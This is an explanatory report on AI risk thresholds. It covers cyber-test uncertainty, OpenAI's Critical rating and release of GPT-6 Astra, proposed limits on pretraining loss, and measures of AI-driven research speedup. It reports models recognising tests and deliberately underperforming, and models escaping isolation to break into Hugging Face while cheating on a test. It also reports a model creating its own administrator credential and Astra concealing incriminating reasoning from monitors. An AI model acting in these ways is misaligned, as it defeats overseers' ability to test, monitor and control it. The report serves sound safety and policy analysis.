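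When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They might train it on examples of successful attacks or remove its tendency to refuse. The developer can try some of this before release but can't test every version people might make over the following years.

### Models that recognize a test

Apart from these sources of error, the model may not perform as well as the setup allows. It can pick up signs that it is in a test, such as a tidy network with no real users, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

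In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and asked which came from tests (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). The best models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. In the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research described experiments in which a model came across a document suggesting that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release. In some cases the model planned in its written reasoning to get questions wrong, and then did so.

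These situations were artificial and don't show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real safety test. But the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared for governments, concluded in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that this makes testing before release less reliable.

The usual remedies for a low score would work less well if a model were deliberately underperforming. If a model fails because it ran out of tokens, a larger budget will raise its score, and testers can tell from the increase that they haven't reached its limit. But if the model is holding back, its score could stay flat at any budget, just as it would if the model lacked the ability. Testers can look for signs of underperformance in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, but finding none is weak evidence that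 the model isn't holding back, because they don't know how often their methods would miss it.

### An error that nobody can calibrate

Testers have no independent measurement of an AI model's true ability to check their scores against, whereas technicians can calibrate a reactor's power detector against a separate measurement of heat. Testers can compare a weak test with a stronger one, but the stronger test may also understate the model's ability, so the difference between the two scores is only the part of the weak test's shortfall that they have found.

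These tests usually underestimate what a model can do. A model that completes an attack can evidently do so under those conditions, but one that fails may only have needed more time or better tools. A score can also be too high if a faulty range lets a model in too easily, as may have happened with Zero Energy, or if the model saw the test's answers during training. Averaging more tests of the same kind usually will not cancel the error, because each score is likely to be too low.

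If developers knew roughly the size of the effect as well as its direction, they could subtract a margin from the threshold, as reactor engineers do. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that estimating this margin would be hard. Raising the budget well above its usual level added an average of 12 percentage points on the mathematics test FrontierMath, with a spread of 11 points. On a medical test and a software test, it added 0.3 points. A margin estimated on one test wouldn't carry over to another, and one estimated for last year's models could be too small for this year's.

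Fixing the budget, the setup and the number of runs in advance makes two companies' results comparable and lets an auditor repeat the test. Otherwise, a company that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose a small budget, stop after several failures or leave out an inconvenient success, and might believe that each choice was reasonable. The rules would also have to cover details such as whether a run that crashes counts as a failure. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, for example, leaves out the runs that didn't finish. That hardly matters after 11 successes, but it could matter a great deal if a rule depends on the first success.

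The same conditions can keep a score low. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no completions at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and an attacker doesn't have to respect the limit. Tools also improve, so a setup that was good when the rule was written will fall behind what criminals use. If the testers update it, they lose the comparison with earlier models. They could avoid part of this problem by running a fixed test for comparison and basing the decision on a second test with the best tools and the largest budget they can afford. McFadyen and her co-authors recommend going further and reporting the score across a wide range of budgets.

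A company would still have to decide which point on that curve should make it act. A criminal group with $10,000 could pay for more than 40 runs of 100 million tokens each at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, and a state could pay for far more. If prices fall, the same sum will buy more attempts each year. The relevant budget therefore depends on three things that no test of the model can measure: who is likely to attack, how much they would spend, and how many failed attempts their targets would overlook.

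## OpenAI's Astra: the first model rated Critical for cyber capability

In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unfinished model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, was far better at hacking than its earlier models. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, the highest level in its safety policy, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

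Within 27 days of that announcement, OpenAI had confirmed the rating and released the model. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer acting on its highest capability threshold. A security breach in July complicates the case because OpenAI was already slowing down in response to it.

### The definition of Critical

A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on previously unknown flaws) against "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if, starting from nothing more than a broad goal, it can plan and carry out complete attacks on hardened targets using "novel strategies".

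OpenAI does not put a number on any of the important terms in its Critical threshold. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Hardened" systems have extra defences, but OpenAI does not specify which. It also does not list the "critical" systems or give a test for whether a strategy is "novel". "All severity levels" could mean that a model must produce the most severe kind of exploit in every system or only in some.

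OpenAI had already lowered this threshold once. To meet it under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Nobody could demonstrate that, and Astra would have failed, since it left most of one outside laboratory's challenges unsolved. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced "all software projects" with "many" hardened critical systems, which a model will reach sooner. Astra therefore met a threshold written largely in 2025, although the part about novel strategies dates from 2023.

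OpenAI did not update its reason for the threshold to match. It still says that exploits for "all software" could let a single actor cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems. This causal claim concerns a greater ability than the one that now triggers action. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not estimate how likely a Critical model is to cause such harm.

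### From the first warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company also began to monitor Astra wherever it could take actions, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

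In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

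In the same post, OpenAI introduced a rule for stopping individual runs. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is more like a reactor trip than anything in OpenAI's capability thresholds, because the company specified the response in advance and the teams are expected to pause if they are unsure. However, the rule is triggered by a model's behavior rather than its capability, and people still have to stop the run.

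OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Which pauses followed the capability finding

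The July breach began during tests of hacking ability. Several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of this to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were largely trying to cheat on a test by finding its solutions elsewhere.

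Astra was not involved. But an internal model from the same family created an administrator credential for itself in OpenAI's systems during a separate test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's posts connect the pauses with the two events as follows:

| Pause | Dates | Cause given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Began immediately after the breach; lifted case by case | The breach |
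| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks, over by 18 August | On 18 August, the breach and Astra's abilities; on 1 September, the breach |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Began by 7 August; much of it still on hold on 18 August | The capability finding |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | Higher safety and security standards, after both events |

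The dates support the 1 September account. OpenAI described the two-week pause as complete on 18 August, 11 days after it announced the capability finding, so the pause must have begun before the announcement. Axios reported on 6 August, in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), that an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also tied the pause to the breach, though OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

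The two-week pause was a response to harm that had already happened. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so the Critical threshold gave no warning of that harm. OpenAI had recognised in its policy that a High model able to get round isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, but it had not run its monitoring system on these tests. It later found that its improved system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

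The remaining measures are clearly linked to the capability finding. OpenAI says the finding led it to pause Astra work that fell short of the controls and to monitor every use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests. The finding also contributed to a delay in the release, but OpenAI had not announced a date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

### The evidence for the rating

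OpenAI presented its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting tested.

Two features of the benchmark make that score less impressive. It gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. The flaws were also public, so Astra's training data may have included them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI acknowledged that such contamination may have inflated the score.

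OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The expert-led assessments came closest to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and watched it attack widely used software. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it broke into that in another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

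Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a similar improvement but a firmer limit on what Astra could do. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

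Whether Astra met the definition depends partly on how "hardened" and "many" are interpreted. OpenAI's experts called the browser and operating system that Astra defeated "hardened", while Irregular reserved "fully hardened" for targets that survived. OpenAI names only two kinds of software in its expert tests, so whether they count as "many" is a matter of judgement. The rating still looks sound, and Astra's later success on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened range supports it. But a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results and stayed within the wording of the policy.

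A score fixed in advance would have left less room for that. OpenAI published such scores for its Critical biology tests but not for the cyber tests. On one biology test, which involves predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the provisional limit was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI based the limit on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that it was difficult to set.

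### What OpenAI had fixed in advance

The policy settled what kind of ability would matter and what kind of response it would require. OpenAI settled most of the rest while it had the model in hand:

| | Written in the 2025 policy | Decided in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A definition in words | Which tests counted, and whether the results met the definition |
| Action | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Pause the Astra work that fell short of new controls |
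| Length of the pause | Not stated | Different for each kind of work |
| Restart | Possible once the safeguards are specified | When OpenAI judged that its new training requirements were in place |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Which safeguards to use, and whether they were good enough |

At least one of the tests was new. The set of 20 recent flaws includes some from August, so OpenAI cannot have finished it before that month, when it raised the alarm. Using recent flaws was a sensible response to contamination, but it also meant that nobody could have agreed beforehand what result on that test would count as Critical.

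In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its policy before any model became Critical. ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to that level. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still defining and introducing the controls, and it let some Astra training continue. Read strictly, the policy arguably required OpenAI to stop all development of the model until the controls were complete.

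OpenAI can reasonably point out that in early August it had not decided that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. It acted on that basis, earlier than the policy's halt requirement strictly demanded. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it considered the safeguards ready. The policy also asked OpenAI's internal advisory group to recommend measures that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Even so, the full halt described in the policy never clearly applied.

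In a worked example OpenAI gave in 2023, staff forecast that a model will become Critical for cyber capability within six months. The company stops training that model until it has reduced the risk to High, and outside auditors, if it can find qualified ones, confirm this before development continues to the Critical level. With Astra, OpenAI instead learned from a few days of tests that the model might already be Critical. It reported outside testing of Astra and of its misuse safeguards, but mentioned no audit when it announced that the large training run had restarted.

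### OpenAI's grounds for release

Astra was still rated Critical when OpenAI released it, so the case for release depended on safeguards. OpenAI considered the risks that a criminal could misuse the model and that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorized.

To assess misuse, OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. The model refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters check requests and answers, so a request the model doesn't refuse may still be blocked. Four outside companies found no bypass of these safeguards that counted as serious under OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found some bypasses that produced help with exploits and took steps to block them.

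Restricting access had a large effect: Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write demonstration exploits under ordinary access, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. These figures provide a little of the evidence on vetted access that Anterola and colleagues lacked, but they don't measure how often criminals would obtain vetted accounts.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorized actions, modelled on the July breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for seriously unwanted behavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

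But the model had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected. Its reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the evidence from the perfect result on the security test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

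OpenAI's threat model covered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems costing billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. It published no probability for any of them, with or without safeguards. After its advisory group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. Readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have changed that decision.

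### Whether the threshold worked

Supporters can point out that OpenAI acted within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, even though it had no validated harm model and could not say how many attacks the release might cause. It paused some work, paid for more monitoring and restricted the functions that security customers would most want. It did this while preparing to sell shares to the public, and did not use the uncertainty as a reason to wait for more evidence.

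Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was not pausing. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

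Sceptics can reply that OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results, designed and approved the safeguards, then released the model within a month. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort but told Axios that its length and rigour would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify the model's alignment internally. OpenAI restarted its large training run on its own authority, which a reactor owner who has crossed a safety limit cannot do.

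The speed of the release alone proves little. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since July, and its policy had always allowed a Critical model to be released with adequate safeguards, so four weeks might have been enough. The more serious problem is that OpenAI had not specified in advance any test result that would have stopped the release.

The threshold appears to have triggered a response, though a smaller one than headlines about a two-week training pause suggested. It had much less influence on when that response ended. The breach, which involved no model rated Critical, probably slowed OpenAI's training at least as much as the threshold did.

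In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, it said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond" the framework, with safeguards throughout training as well as at release. A new version of the framework could name the tests for the next Critical model and the evidence needed to end a pause. It could also leave more to OpenAI's judgement, as Anthropic's and xAI's rewritten policies do.

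## Pretraining loss and research speed: limits without a path to harm

OpenAI's definition of Critical described something an attacker could use, but OpenAI never estimated how much damage would follow. In 2026 researchers proposed two triggers that leave out both attackers and damage. One is how well a model predicts text, and the other is how fast AI is improving. Supporters argue that developers may need to slow down before anybody knows which dangerous ability will come next.

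### What pretraining loss measures

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage of training called pretraining. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss is the average, over some body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 50%, 80%, 10% and 25%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 4.60 ÷ 4 = 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both the loss and the perplexity.

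Developers calculate the loss on text they kept out of the training data. They don't have to choose tools or decide how many attempts to pay for, so they avoid most of the problems that make cyber range results hard to interpret. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an "excellent research tool" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

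### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that the industry should use loss in shared safety standards.

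The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

That may be close. In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

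Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects those monitors to get worse as models improve, and Astra was already better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote.

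The proposal has two merits that the company policies mostly lack. Developers would agree in advance on what ends a pause as well as what starts it, and the limit would apply to dangers that nobody has listed. A threshold for biological weapons doesn't apply to a model that is dangerous in some other way, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

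But he did not give a value for the first limit, and it is hard to see how anyone would derive one. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 47%, and 0.70 means about 50%. That change does not explain why a model would become dangerous. The case for expecting trouble near 0.70 extrapolates from the abilities that appeared at earlier losses, and even those came as a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

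### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique best known from school examinations. The calculation estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

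| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. That is well over a year's progress, since the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on the public version of the index. According to oaoage, Anthropic found the same thing in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

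OpenAI's graph leads to a similar conclusion over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which he takes to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. A developer tracking only loss would have seen little change while models learned to reason through long problems. OpenAI says that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports. The measurement is so stable partly because a larger budget for reasoning doesn't affect it, which also means that it misses an ability attackers can buy.

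Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to improve a model. A model trained to raise its score can learn to do so by cheating. OpenAI's models were largely trying to cheat on a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July. If Kaplan is right, crossing the limit would in some cases be safer than staying within it.

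### Units and loopholes

The remaining drawback on Kaplan's list is that technical choices can change the loss. One is the choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 130 for each. The first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the second's into 195. Their losses per token are then 130 ÷ 130 = 1.00 and 130 ÷ 195 = 0.67. The second model would be past Pachocki's window, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

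Davidmanheim says Anthropic and OpenAI differ in this way because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word. Each company also uses its own test data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Both problems look fixable. An auditor could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the main developers (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

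Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to keep the measured loss high. Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an absurd example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss if a Z appears in the test, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to detect a subtler one they might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden capabilities. That further training would be a form of elicitation, which measuring loss was supposed to avoid.

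Auditors might also have trouble deciding what counts as manipulation. For example, a company might train a model to predict several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons and end up with a higher loss on the standard test.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if developers stopped reducing loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the capabilities index from its release date and its loss, corrected for differences in tokenizers. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) did not require a lower loss.

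On these figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers who couldn't improve pretrained models would put more people and computing power into the later stages. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, but he found that the kind of text made little difference. This partly answers critics who suspected that OpenAI's curve was steep only because recent models train on more code.

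Larsen and colleagues worry that, under a limit, researchers would go on finding better pretraining methods without using them in large models. If the industry then relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, developers could use several years' discoveries at once. Someone could also steal the discoveries and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then make further progress despite the limit.

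They support the limit anyway, because even a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare, and the industry could improve a flawed standard once it had one. They analyse a simple version, in which developers train no model to a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. Nobody has to calculate where danger begins to apply this version, because it is justified by the claim that security and control of AI systems are already inadequate. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to slow down whatever the loss is, but the same argument can't be used to choose the loss at which developers should stop next time.

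According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tests of a model could in principle provide the first two, but the third depends on what is happening inside a company. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

### Thresholds for the speed of research

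Developers were worried about AI speeding up AI research before they began talking about loss limits. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, abilities could grow faster than people can test them or put safeguards in place. For example, if evaluators need six months to find out what a new model can do, and progress is five times its usual speed, the field will make two and a half years of progress at the old pace before they finish.

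This explains why speed matters but not how anyone would get hurt. Anterola and colleagues based their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. For AI research, they used the rate of progress instead, because faster research could worsen several harms rather than lead to one in particular. These include loss of control over AI systems and a dangerous concentration of power.

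The three main developers had already written thresholds that refer to speed:

| Source | Threshold for research speed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate, within one year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | An improvement as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
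| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 (2025) | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Anterola and colleagues' common version (2026) | Progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months |

The companies also described abilities that would be dangerous whatever the speed. For example, OpenAI's Critical level includes a superhuman AI research scientist, and a model reaches one of DeepMind's levels if it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI.

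Anterola's group say that their version covers the language of all three companies. The arithmetic partly supports this. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress, and nine more at the normal rate bring the total to 24, which matches Anthropic's two years of progress in one year. But a company whose models improved at twice the normal rate all year would also reach 24 months, without ever meeting the five-times rule.

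### Detecting a break in the trend

In the common version, researchers choose a measure of progress, work out how fast it has been rising, and check whether it rises significantly faster with new models. Choices at each step can change the answer.

The choice of measure may matter most. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. If loss were the measure, OpenAI would have passed the five-times threshold months ago. This is partly because loss had hardly moved in the preceding years, while models improved a great deal by other means, so the old trend was very easy to exceed. On the capabilities index, no published estimate for a leading developer is anywhere near five.

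Epoch AI found a similar disagreement when it tested four measures for an earlier acceleration, around the time reasoning models appeared. One measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on that sort of task, which may be why progress stayed steady.

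Even a good index has arbitrary units. Nobody can show that a gain from 130 to 140 is the same amount of ability as a gain from 150 to 160, so a claim that ability is growing "twice as fast" depends partly on how the designers spaced the scale.

Finding the break is a statistical problem much like monitoring a clinical trial. An analyst who picks the date of a speedup after looking at the graph will find breaks in some trends that never changed. Three months also contain few releases. At 16.6 points a year, the leading models gain about 4 points in a normal quarter. If each score could easily be wrong by 3 points (an invented figure), the difference between two scores could easily be wrong by √(9 + 9), or about 4. A doubling of speed would add only 4 points, too few to distinguish from this error. At five times the speed, models would gain about 21 points in the quarter, which would be clearly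 visible.

A large factor therefore makes the test reliable but insensitive. A gain of 21 points in a quarter would nearly match the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which took OpenAI about 11 months.

The test also gives a late warning, because it requires three months of progress at five times the normal speed. By then, 15 months' worth of ordinary progress has already happened. The delay is longer if researchers date models by their public release, because a company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. Engineers, by contrast, set a reactor trip so that the control rods are in place before the fuel reaches its safety limit. A shorter test would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

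### Code counts and staff surveys

Developers could get an earlier warning from measures of how their own staff work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The answer depends heavily on how much of research is coding. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is half the work, eight times the code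 gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the research. If coding is a quarter of the work, it gives 1.7 times. Both figures fall if only half of the added code is useful.

Asking researchers directly has not worked much better. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were crude, and people are known to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but did not accept the argument for it. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it.

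### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure research speed so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but provided free use of its models.

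METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

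The staff were confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training compute. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the speed would be about 1.18 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The cause matters for a trigger because a company's lucky discovery would break the trend without any help from AI, and the rule would go off for a reason unrelated to the danger it was meant to catch.

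OpenAI can report its loss to two decimal places from one calculation on a fixed sample of text, while METR needed months of access and judgement to reach an answer that could be off by half in either direction. But METR's question is much closer to what people fear, because an AI company that speeds up its own research leaves everyone less time to make the next model safe. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

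Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR says the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. The redactions may well have been justified, since a cautious company should not publish a detailed account of how to speed up AI research, but competitors and regulators can't base a shared trigger on numbers they never see.

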